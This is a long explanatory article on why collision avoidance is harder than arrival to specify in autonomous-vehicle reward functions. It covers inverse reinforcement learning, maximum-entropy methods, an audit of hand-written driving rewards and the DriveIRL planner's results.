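# Learning the objectives of autonomous vehicles from driving demonstrations: why cooperating to avoid collisions is harder to specify than arriving quickly

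## How a driving objective is written down and how it is inferred from driving

In an autonomous vehicle, a computer program steers, brakes and accelerates. Engineers commonly define better and worse driving with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the program chooses actions to maximize the total. (A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.) Engineers can write the reward function by hand or infer it from demonstrations, which are recordings of driving by people or simulated drivers. Inferring it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Whether handwritten or inferred, the reward function for a car in traffic usually has an arrival term, which depends on the car's own progress, speed or time of arrival, and a collision-avoidance term, which depends on where the car is relative to other road users.

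Both terms matter at a four-way stop, where all four roads have stop signs. Every driver wants to get through soon without a crash, but these shared goals don't determine who should yield. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the vehicle that arrives first has the right of way, and in a tie drivers yield to the vehicle on their right. When four cars stop at nearly the same time, every driver has a car on the right, so this rule doesn't settle who goes first. A columnist for The Spokesman-Review could find no answer to that case in Washington State's driver guide, and the columnist's solution is to accelerate at once while the others hesitate.

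In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) write that the "competitive objective of arriving at the destination quickly is clearly defined", whereas cooperation to avoid collisions "in various traffic control systems is more ambiguous". They add that such driving is easy to demonstrate, that it has several equilibria (combinations of behaviour in which no driver gains by changing their own behaviour alone), and that learning correct objectives for it is an unsolved problem. They make these claims in their introduction to motivate a new learning method, and do not argue for them at length. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "avoiding collisions" means.

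### What avoiding a collision can mean

Avoiding collisions sometimes just means not touching another car, which is easy to write down. In the simulated intersection that Haynam and colleagues used, a car earns 2 for reaching its destination and loses 4 for hitting another car. The simulator can check either event without any judgement. Drivers fully share an interest in avoiding contact, since a crash is bad for everyone in it. If avoiding contact were all that mattered, collision avoidance would be about as well defined as arrival.

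Drivers also keep a margin from other cars, and the right size for it is much less obvious. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action near the junction that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbour closer together, and −1 for one that moves them further apart. This reward covers speed matching but not merging a safe distance behind one car without ending up too close in front of the next, which they say needs further tuning. A two-metre gap is plenty in a car park but reckless at highway speed. The drivers' interests also begin to diverge here, because both want a gap but whoever slows down to make it loses time.

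When drivers meet at a junction, all of them are better off with some settled order than with none, but each would rather go first. Traffic rules decide many cases and leave others to judgement. Denning, in *Who Has the Right of Way?*, explains that right of way in North Carolina depends on whether the driver on the left, considering distances, speeds and other circumstances, should expect a danger of collision unless he waits, rather than on a fraction of a second. According to a columnist in Kitsap Daily News, Washington's statute requires a driver who has stopped to yield to any vehicle that is in the intersection or close enough to be an immediate hazard. The familiar rule of first come, first served is the driver guide's interpretation and does not appear in the statute. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* advises drivers who have stopped to roll slowly forward to show that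 they intend to go.

The California DMV also tells drivers to give up the right of way when that will help prevent a collision. A reward for keeping to the proper order would therefore need an exception, and under the DMV's handbook drivers must judge for themselves when it applies. Success on contact, margin or order does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a car that never leaves the stop line touches nobody and keeps an excellent margin, but it blocks the drivers behind it. Haynam and colleagues use a single phrase for contact, margin and order. Their claim looks weakest for contact and most plausible for order, where the drivers' interests conflict.

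### From situations and actions to a single number

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, has a standard vocabulary for such problems. Take a car that has stopped at the line just as a second car stops on its right, and divide time into seconds. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of both cars. The *action* is what the program does next: go or wait. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness, such as "if the other car is stationary, go nine times in ten". The *reward* is the number for the current step. The *return* adds up the rewards over the whole drive, after shrinking later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

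return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

For instance, r₃ is the reward after three seconds. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return, in the formulation for driving given in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose that crossing takes three seconds, that γ is 0.9, and that the rewards are the 2 and −4 from the simulated intersection. A car that goes at once and gets through has a return of 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46. If it lets the other car cross first, it arrives at the sixth second and its return falls to 2 × 0.9⁶, or about 1.06. If both cars go and collide after two seconds, the return is −4 × 0.9², or −3.24. Without discounting (γ = 1), going first and going second would both return 2, and the program would not favor either. The competition for the right of way therefore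 comes entirely from the discount factor, as Haynam and colleagues note of their own intersection. Even the "clearly defined" half of their contrast depends on a discount factor that somebody has to choose.

Real driving involves more than arriving and crashing. The usual device is to measure several features of a drive, multiply each by a weight and add them up:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + wₖ × featureₖ

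Speed might carry a positive weight, and hard braking or a small gap a negative one. The weights determine the car's behaviour, for example how many seconds of delay it accepts to avoid one close pass. In the stop-line example, suppose the other car goes with probability p, and waiting takes three seconds whatever the other car does. Going then scores 1.46 × (1 − p) − 3.24 × p, which beats the 1.06 for waiting only while p is below about 8 per cent. If the designer makes the crash penalty ten times as large, the threshold drops to roughly 1.2 per cent. Without a bug in either program, the car with the smaller penalty pulls out when the other driver looks fairly sure to wait, while the car with the larger one may sit at the line for a long time in busy traffic.

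*Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade off different goals. Rahmani and colleagues later warned that simple rewards may lead to unintended behaviour, and that rewards with many objectives are hard to tune. Adjusting the weights also cannot make a reward account for something that none of its features measure. For example, if no feature measures whose turn it is, no setting of the weights will reward taking turns.

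### Inferring the reward from the driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recorded drives and finds the reward function that best explains them. Researchers can instead use imitation learning, which trains a program to copy the recorded actions directly. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward function transfers better than a copied policy. A small change in the surroundings can make the policy useless, whereas the reward function may still apply or only need to be extended to the new situations.

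Typically, the analyst first chooses the features and measures them in every recorded drive. The analyst then chooses a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how drivers' goals relate to their actions. The algorithm starts with a trial weight for each feature, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, compares the result with the recordings and adjusts the weights. It repeats this until the computed behaviour matches the recordings as closely as possible.

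Many reward functions are consistent with the same driving. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and found that a large set of reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every drive optimal, including the recorded one. A constant reward of 5 per second does the same if all drives last equally long. When durations differ, a constant reward can favour some drives over others, as −1 for every second until arrival favours short trips. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function trivial when every policy has the same expected return under it.

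Less trivial reward functions can also be indistinguishable. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does shifting reward in time. For example, an analyst can add a bonus for entering the intersection if an equal amount, adjusted for the discount factor γ, is subtracted when the car leaves. More generally, the analyst can choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of the trip and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The total discounted reward of every drive from the same starting point then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of drives stays the same. An analyst therefore cannot tell from recordings of one intersection whether the driver values entering it or only getting home.

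More data of the same kind will not remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) stress in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that, under each of the common behavioural models, a whole set of reward functions remains possible even if the observer knows the driver's policy exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The guarantee does not cover a car that uses the reward at a differently shaped junction, because reward functions that produce the same driving on the old road can produce different driving on the new one. Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong assumption about the discount factor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a problem at a stop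 sign if, as in the example above, the discount factor is the only source of the drivers' hurry.

### The maximum-entropy model

People do not drive optimally. If a method assumed they did, one clumsy stop would rule out every reward function except trivial ones. Many later methods therefore assume a noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) driver, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value of the action). Such a driver chooses better actions more often, and a larger β means they pick the best action more reliably.

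Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a related model of whole drives to predict the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They had GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving, and to their knowledge this was the largest IRL problem anyone had tried. Their 22 features described road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. None described other cars, so the model deals almost entirely with arriving rather than with cooperating to avoid collisions.

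Many probability distributions over drives reproduce the average features in a set of recordings. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the most evenly spread one, on the grounds that any other would build in preferences for which the features give no evidence. When actions have predictable outcomes, the result is

P(drive) = exp(w · f(drive)) / Z(w)

where f(drive) is the list of feature totals along the drive, w · f(drive) multiplies each total by its weight and adds them up, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible drives, which makes the probabilities add to one. Two drives with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a drive about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits whatever the driver does, because it now predicts that all drives are equally common, and real drivers do not behave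 like that.

This differs slightly from noisy choice at each step. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Their model assigns each route a probability of one third. A model of noisy choice at each step assigns one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the other two.

To find the weights, the algorithm makes the recorded drives as probable as possible by climbing in the direction

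observed average features − average features the model expects

If the recorded drivers brake hard less often than the model predicts, the weight on hard braking goes down. The adjustments stop when the model's average for each feature matches the drivers' average. If the outcomes of actions are predictable, the search can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Abbeel and Ng had already shown that if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a program that matches the averages does as well as the demonstrator, even if no one knows the true weights.

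A toy example shows that weights can reproduce a driver's choices without capturing the driver's objective. A driver who meets another car at a stop sign can either go at once, with no delay and one close pass, or wait three seconds and have no close pass. In 100 recordings the driver waits 80 times, so the averages are 2.4 seconds of delay and 0.2 close passes. With both weights at zero, the model predicts an even split, with averages of 1.5 seconds and 0.5 close passes. The rule therefore raises the weight on delay (2.4 − 1.5 = +0.9) and lowers the weight on close passes (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). It settles at about +0.42 per second of delay and −0.14 per close pass. These weights reproduce the 80 to 20 split exactly, but the positive weight on delay implies that the driver likes waiting in itself.

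The recordings determine only three times the delay weight minus the close-pass weight, and infinitely many pairs of weights give the same value. Crossings of an empty intersection can separate the two weights. If the same driver chooses between the same two delays there and takes the extra three seconds in only 5 of 100 crossings, the delay weight must be about −0.98. The close-pass weight is then −4.33, so the driver would accept about 4.4 seconds of delay to avoid a close pass. The delay weight is now identifiable from the empty-intersection crossings alone, meaning that other values would fit the data visibly worse. The close-pass weight can be inferred only from encounters with other cars, where delay also affects the driver's choices. Outside a toy case, the driver's guesses about what the other car will do affect those choices too.

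### Several drivers at once

So far we have treated the other car as part of the environment. A Markov game instead has several agents, each with its own actions and reward function. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions, and each agent's reward may depend on everyone's actions too. Two cars at a stop line make a small Markov game, because a driver's reward for going is 1.46 or −3.24 depending on what the other driver does. IRL then has to recover one reward function per driver, which Haynam and colleagues attempt for simulated cars.

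Driving is a general-sum game, in which the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and in a fully cooperative game all the players have the same reward. With the numbers above, a driver who waits instead of crashing is better off by more than four points, while going first rather than second is worth only 0.4. The shared interest in avoiding a crash is about ten times larger than the conflict over who goes first, but it does not determine which car should move.

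A Nash equilibrium is a set of behaviours in which no one would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose the car on the right goes and the car on the left waits. The right-hand driver would lose 0.4 by waiting, and the left-hand driver would cause a crash by going, so neither has a reason to change. With the same reward functions, it is also an equilibrium for the left-hand car to go first. Under California's rule for ties, the right-hand car goes first, and an observer who sees drivers follow the rule may learn more about it than about how patient either driver is.

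## Hand-written rewards in published driving research

Engineers who write a driving reward by hand have to decide how heavily to weigh a crash against a prompt arrival. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers made that decision in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors, because only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive.

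Knox and colleagues also devised eight checks for flaws in a reward function, most of which do not require training a car on it. Some of the checks are for omissions. Each of the ten rewards left out at least one thing that they think a driving reward needs to cover, such as fuel, passengers' experience or obeying the law. This section describes the checks that bear on the trade-off between arriving and not crashing.

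### Rewarding a style of driving

Reward shaping means giving points for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for the outcomes themselves. It is tempting because a car that learns by trial and error may take a long time to reach its destination even once, and it learns nothing from a bonus for arriving until it does. But the car can end up pursuing the points for these behaviours even when that makes its driving worse.

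Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their racing-game car took poor lines through the track partly because the reward held it to the centre. Shaping can be done safely, for example with the function Φ from the previous section, which leaves the ranking of drives unchanged. But eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight offered such a guarantee or separated the hints from the true objective.

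Some of the hints concerned other road users. One reward gave points for distance from other vehicles, and another, by Li and Czarnecki, penalized a car for hesitating at a stop sign when it had the right of way. Knox and colleagues count both as shaping, though they acknowledge that the classification is subjective. The classification matters here because if margins and turn-taking are only means of avoiding contact, a reward for arriving without crashing is complete without them, and a good enough learner should discover them. But if people also mind being cut off or passed too closely when nobody gets hurt, a reward that leaves out margins and turn-taking is missing part of the objective.

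### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives half of its route and then crashes. Knox and colleagues estimated how nine of the ten rewards would score these two outcomes (in the tenth task, collisions appeared to be impossible). The crash scored higher under seven of the nine.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It subtracts 2 points when the car leaves its lane completely and 0.00002 for a crash that does the maximum damage. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. A completed trip scores 1,003, so crashing still lowers the score, but almost entirely because the car misses the last 500 metres of progress.

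Another of the seven, which Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka wrote for a roundabout, subtracts 10 for a collision and 1 for every second, so a crash lowers the total as much as ten seconds of delay. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) note in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by driving into it than by waiting, once the penalties for lost time exceed the penalty for the crash.

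Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount factor in training. Discounting would not fix a reward like CARLA's, because the points for progress come before the crash and so shrink less than the penalty does.

### How many crashes a reward will accept

A drive that is certain to end in a crash is an extreme case. Real drivers face a small risk and sometimes decide it is too large, for example when they stay at home in a snowstorm. To find the risk at which a reward would make the same decision, let G stand for the total score of a drive and let p be the probability that the drive succeeds, with a crash halfway if it does not. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

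G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues call this value of p the indifference point. If a hypothetical reward gives 100 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash, then p = 900/1,000, or 0.9, and the reward favours driving whenever more than nine trips in ten succeed.

To make such numbers easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert them into distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip itself covers half a route, so

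km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

With p = 0.9 and a route of 2 km, the result is 9.5 × 2 = 19 km, so a car that crashes every 20 km scores higher than one that stays parked. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 km between crashes on the same route would have to set the crash score at about −5 million. The threshold also rises with the length of the route, so with the original −900 and routes of 10 km, it is 95 km per collision instead of 19.

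For the seven rewards that rank a halfway crash above parking, no probability solves the equation, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash. The equation has a solution for the other two. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Under their reward, driving breaks even with parking at one crash for about every five successful crossings, or 0.11 km per collision. The strictest of the nine rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its break-even point is one crash per 25 successful drives of 40 metres each, or 1.02 km per collision.

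For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness raises the risk. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this. A car that crashes about 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward.

The comparison is rough. Some collisions are not reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game. The LeTS-Drive result also depends on impact speed, because its penalty grows with the square of that speed, and Knox and colleagues assumed a speed close to walking pace. For an impact at 10 metres per second, with nothing else changed, the same formula would give about 45 km per collision. That is still far below the drunk teenager's figure, which must be around 2,000 km if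 it is 2,000 times the LeTS-Drive result.

In the simulated intersection of Haynam and colleagues, a car gets 2 points for arriving and −4 for a collision. If a parked car scores 0 and there is no discounting, a car that crashes once for every two successful crossings does as well as one that stays parked. They built the simulation to study learning, and nobody proposes to use it on the road. But it shows that including a collision penalty is much easier than choosing its size. Researchers chose collision penalties thousands of times too small by the standard of ordinary driving.

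This evidence supports only part of the contrast between arriving and cooperating. The weight on collisions sets the trade-off between arrival and collisions, so difficulty in setting it is as much about arrival as about collisions. The calculation also takes the chance of a crash as given, so it shows that the weight is hard to set even when other drivers' choices are left out. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA, is likewise limited to settings with a single learning car.

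### Why designers keep the penalty low

A harsh crash penalty can teach an unskilled learner not to drive. Suppose that a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores −5 million, as in the example above, and that the learner still crashes once in every hundred trips. Its average score is about −49,900 per trip, so it does better by staying parked. That is the right choice given how badly it drives, but it will never improve if it stops driving.

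Later experiments have had the same problem. *DriveMind* (2025) trained cars on a reward that only penalized collisions, and the cars settled at speeds near zero. This is an extreme case, since the reward offered nothing for progress. With a fuller reward that included a heavy collision penalty, the cars moved but were often too cautious.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a program that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty during training. In the example, a crash penalty of 5,000 points would be small enough to keep the beginner driving, at an average of about 49 points per trip. When the program crashes only once in 10,000 trips, the designer can raise the penalty to 500,000 and the average stays about the same. The designer keeps raising the penalty until it reaches the value they believe is right. The low early penalty is temporary shaping, and the true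 objective does not change. The reply seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and leave a demonstration to future research.

Designers mostly chose their rewards by trial and error. All eight groups who told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward had written down a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at the result and changed the weights or the features. A weight chosen this way reflects what worked with one learning algorithm, in one simulator, after a certain amount of training, rather than anyone's view of how much risk is acceptable, and it may work badly elsewhere. Knox and colleagues object to some of this tuning, but accept it for shaping terms and when watching a car drive changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

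### Rewards since the audit

Abouelazm and colleagues reported similar findings in a 2024 review. Most of the rewards they reviewed were plain sums or sums with hand-tuned weights, and the simplest collision penalties were the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Several of the papers also appear in the earlier audit, so their evidence is not fully independent. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

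Some newer rewards correct particular faults. *CRAFT* (2026) increases the collision penalty with the speed of impact and penalizes the car for going too slowly only when the way ahead is clear. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the collision penalty large enough to outweigh every other goal, and adds a penalty for unnecessary stops to keep the car from becoming overcautious.

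Other recent rewards resemble those the auditors examined. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress, speed, a penalty for straying from the lane centre and a penalty for crashing. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these final scores count and a parked car gets 0, a car that hits five vehicles for every two arrivals scores the same as one that stays parked. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusted its reward by trial and error. It first rewarded every second of forward motion, but the car was too conservative, so the researchers switched to rewarding high speed. Large-scale self-play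 also uses hand-written rewards. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask draws the collision penalty at random.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) redesigned the reward more thoroughly in *CaRL*. They had trained cars on the reward from Roach, an earlier driving program, which is partly based on matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a stationary car gets the full reward for matching it. Some cars learned to stay still through the green light and wait for the next red one, because waiting earned a high reward without risking a collision.

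The CaRL reward instead depends mainly on the share of the route completed, up to a total of 100. Speeding and similar faults reduce the reward, while a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 further point. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the collision penalty small so that an untrained policy would not score worse for driving than for staying still. They also left out any reward for speed of arrival, reasoning that the discount factor already favors arriving sooner.

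This reward still fails the audit's preference test, because a car that completes half of the route and crashes scores about 49, while a parked car scores 0. Yet the trained cars hit other vehicles far less often than Roach did on the same CARLA benchmark, at a rate of 0.36 against 2.42. They had 30 times as much training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the reward alone. Still, the result shows a limit of the test, which measures how much risk a car would accept under a reward, not how often a well-trained car will crash. With enough practice, a car can learn to avoid collisions simply because they end the drive. The amount of risk it would accept matters more when it cannot avoid some risk and has to decide whether to go at all.

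Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward again for nuPlan, a simulator built from real recordings, because their cars had started to drive aggressively. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early gained nothing more by avoiding infractions for the rest of the scene. They therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for getting through the scene without a serious infraction. A parked car now scores 60, and a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene scores 49.6, so this version passes the preference test. The indifference formula gives p/(1 − p) = (60 − 49.6)/(100 − 60) = 0.26, so a car that crashes almost four times for each successful drive still scores as well on average as a parked one.

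Many developers now train a program to imitate human driving, then refine it with rewards. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that these rewards often come straight from benchmark scores, which combine collisions, progress, comfort and other measures by fixed rules. They write that such rules often miss "whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed". In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) instead based part of the reward on risk assessments by models trained on images and text. Their cars kept collision rates low in simulation even without an explicit collision penalty. Such a reward may capture dangers that a distance measurement misses, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. But it makes the trade-off between delay and danger harder to find, because nobody has written it down.

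### Putting a price on delay and danger

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The reward for a drive would be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone affected. Because all the terms would share a unit, the designer would no longer need to invent weights. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which agencies use to weigh spending against small changes in the risk of death.

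With invented prices of $20 for an hour of a traveller's time and $50,000 for an average crash, a three-second delay costs about 1.7 cents, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 3 million. People could dispute either price, but they would understand what they were disputing, unlike with a penalty of −10.

Money would not remove every difficulty, even in specifying the objective of arriving. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed, and compared a ride service that always stops halfway with one that cancels half of its trips and completes the rest. Both average 50 per cent progress, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels. The objective is clearly defined when the car arrives, but the harm of stopping halfway depends on where the passenger is left and why they were travelling, which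 is information the car will rarely have.

Prices would give a designer less guidance on which car should give way. If two cars reach a stop line together and their passengers' time is worth the same, the total cost is the same whichever goes first. If one car carries four people and the other carries one, the total cost is lower when the fuller car goes first, but California's rule for ties gives priority to the car on the right. A designer could add a cost for breaking the rule, but would first have to decide how large it should be.

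If the other driver added up everyone's costs in the same way, both cars would also have the same reward, and the encounter would be a fully cooperative game. Human drivers will not do this, and even two cars with identical rewards would have two equilibria to choose between.

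## Learning one driver's objective, from highway tests to the Las Vegas Strip

Inferring a reward from demonstrations would spare engineers from choosing its weights by trial and error. Most early attempts inferred only the demonstrator's objective and treated the other cars as obstacles that followed recorded paths or responded by a fixed formula. Researchers have since compared this simplification with a model of driving as a game between drivers, using recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C. Even with only one driver's objective to recover, these early methods learned a good deal about speed and spacing but almost nothing about how bad a crash is.

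### From a simulated highway to real roundabouts

Abbeel and Ng tested their 2004 method on a simulated three-lane highway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred the right-hand lane. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The features recorded which lane the car was in, or which side of the road it had driven off, and its distance from the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision.

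Their algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to a list, and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each of the five driving styles, and all five resembled the demonstrations.

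The car always travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than everyone else, so the reward had no term for arrival. It did have a weight for collisions, which was informative when the driver crashed. The nasty driver was in collision at 12 per cent of the recorded moments, and the weight was +0.23. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, colliding 6 per cent of the time, and the weight was close to zero (+0.01). The two careful styles had no collisions. Their weights were −0.08 and −0.11, but the recordings don't show that the driver minded crashes more in the second style. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

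In *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used maximum-entropy IRL to reproduce the styles of individual drivers on real highways. The maximum-entropy formula requires an average over all possible drives, and there are infinitely many. They replaced the average with the single best drive under the current weights. Their program had to recompute that drive each time it adjusted the weights.

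In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen instead compared the human's drive with about 4,000 alternatives at a time. Seven of their reward's 12 features described the car's motion, such as its acceleration, its jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and how far its speed was from a target. Others described the road, including the distance to the lane centre and the kerb. When learning started from random weights, it brought the planned path 73 per cent closer to the human's on straight roads and 43 per cent closer on curvy ones. When it started from weights an expert had tuned by hand, the gains were 22 and 4 per cent. But the researchers recorded the drives in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, so the weights hold no information about other road users.

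Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, added a second car. They took 233 pairs of drives from recordings of a roundabout, each with one car merging while another was already in it. Besides speed, acceleration and jerk, they measured how close the two cars would come within the next second, and whether they were approaching the point where their paths cross from about the same distance. On pairs held back from training, the predicted path was on average 7 cm from the real one, and the error was hardly larger at merging sites not used in training. Kuderer and his co-authors' method had an error of 14 cm on the same pairs and needed 21 hours of computing instead of five minutes.

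This is fair evidence that a single-driver method can learn something about spacing. It doesn't extend to crashes, because Wu and colleagues built their set of alternative drives so that none involved a collision.

### How DriveIRL chooses a trajectory

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) used a learned reward to drive a real car in heavy city traffic, which they believe nobody had done before. They worked at Motional, which develops self-driving cars. Their planner, DriveIRL, generates a set of possible trajectories, discards the unsafe ones and follows the one with the highest learned score. It then repeats the process with new information.

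The generator builds trajectories without machine learning, by combining the route from a detailed map with a range of constant accelerations, from braking hard at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted from the middle of its lane, the generator adds curves of several fixed radii to bring it back. This usually produces 50 to 150 trajectories, all of which stay on the route and are physically possible for the car.

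The safety filter is also handwritten. For each trajectory, it checks what would happen if the car followed the plan for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s² from the start. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter rejects the trajectory. The one-second delay is meant to ensure that the car can still brake safely after starting a move. This guarantee depends on the filter's assumptions, though. DriveIRL's own trajectories include braking at 5 m/s², and a driver ahead who braked that hard would violate the assumption about other vehicles.

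Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the trajectory under test holds that speed. The car in front would stop in about 32 metres. DriveIRL's car would cover 15 metres before braking and about 50 more while braking, since the filter also limits how abruptly the brakes come on. The trajectory therefore passes only if the gap is at least 35 metres or so, which is 2.3 seconds of travel. At 5 m/s the required gap is about 10 metres. Trajectories that slow down at once can pass with a smaller gap. The filter therefore rules out a good deal of ordinary close following as well as obvious crashes.

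A neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters scores whatever is left. Its inputs are still features that engineers chose:

- the time until the car would hit another road user, ignoring anything more than four seconds away
- the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed
- the greatest jerk and the greatest sideways acceleration
- how well the trajectory continues the car's motion over the past second
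- how closely it keeps to the speed limit

The network turns each feature into a number between −1 and 1, taking the other features into account, and adds these numbers using learned weights. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it by maximum-entropy IRL on about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, cut into 11-second scenarios. They mainly wanted the car to follow other traffic well, and they removed every scenario with a lane change. About 15 per cent of the scenarios took place at intersections, but none of the features indicates whose turn it is to go.

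### What Phan-Minh and colleagues measured

In simulation, the planner drove for ten seconds at a time while the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The table compares DriveIRL, with and without its filter, to two simpler planners. One is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that balances a desired speed against a safe gap. The other holds its speed and stays in its lane. The maximum safety and progress scores are 1, the human driver's score. The last column is the average distance from where the human drove, plus a penalty for pointing the wrong way.

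| Planner | Safety | Collisions | Tailgating | Progress | Distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.930 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.916 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.891 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.987 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.902 | 3.96 |

The learned score made the car drive much more like a person than the standard formula did, but it reduced collisions only slightly. The filter cut tailgating by about two thirds but slightly reduced the car's progress. These results may understate DriveIRL's safety, because a replayed car doesn't slow down if the planner drives more slowly than the human did.

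Phan-Minh and colleagues also retrained the network with one feature missing at a time. Removing the time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055, by far the largest increase for any feature. The network had evidently learned to keep clear of other cars, even though no recording showed what happens when a driver doesn't.

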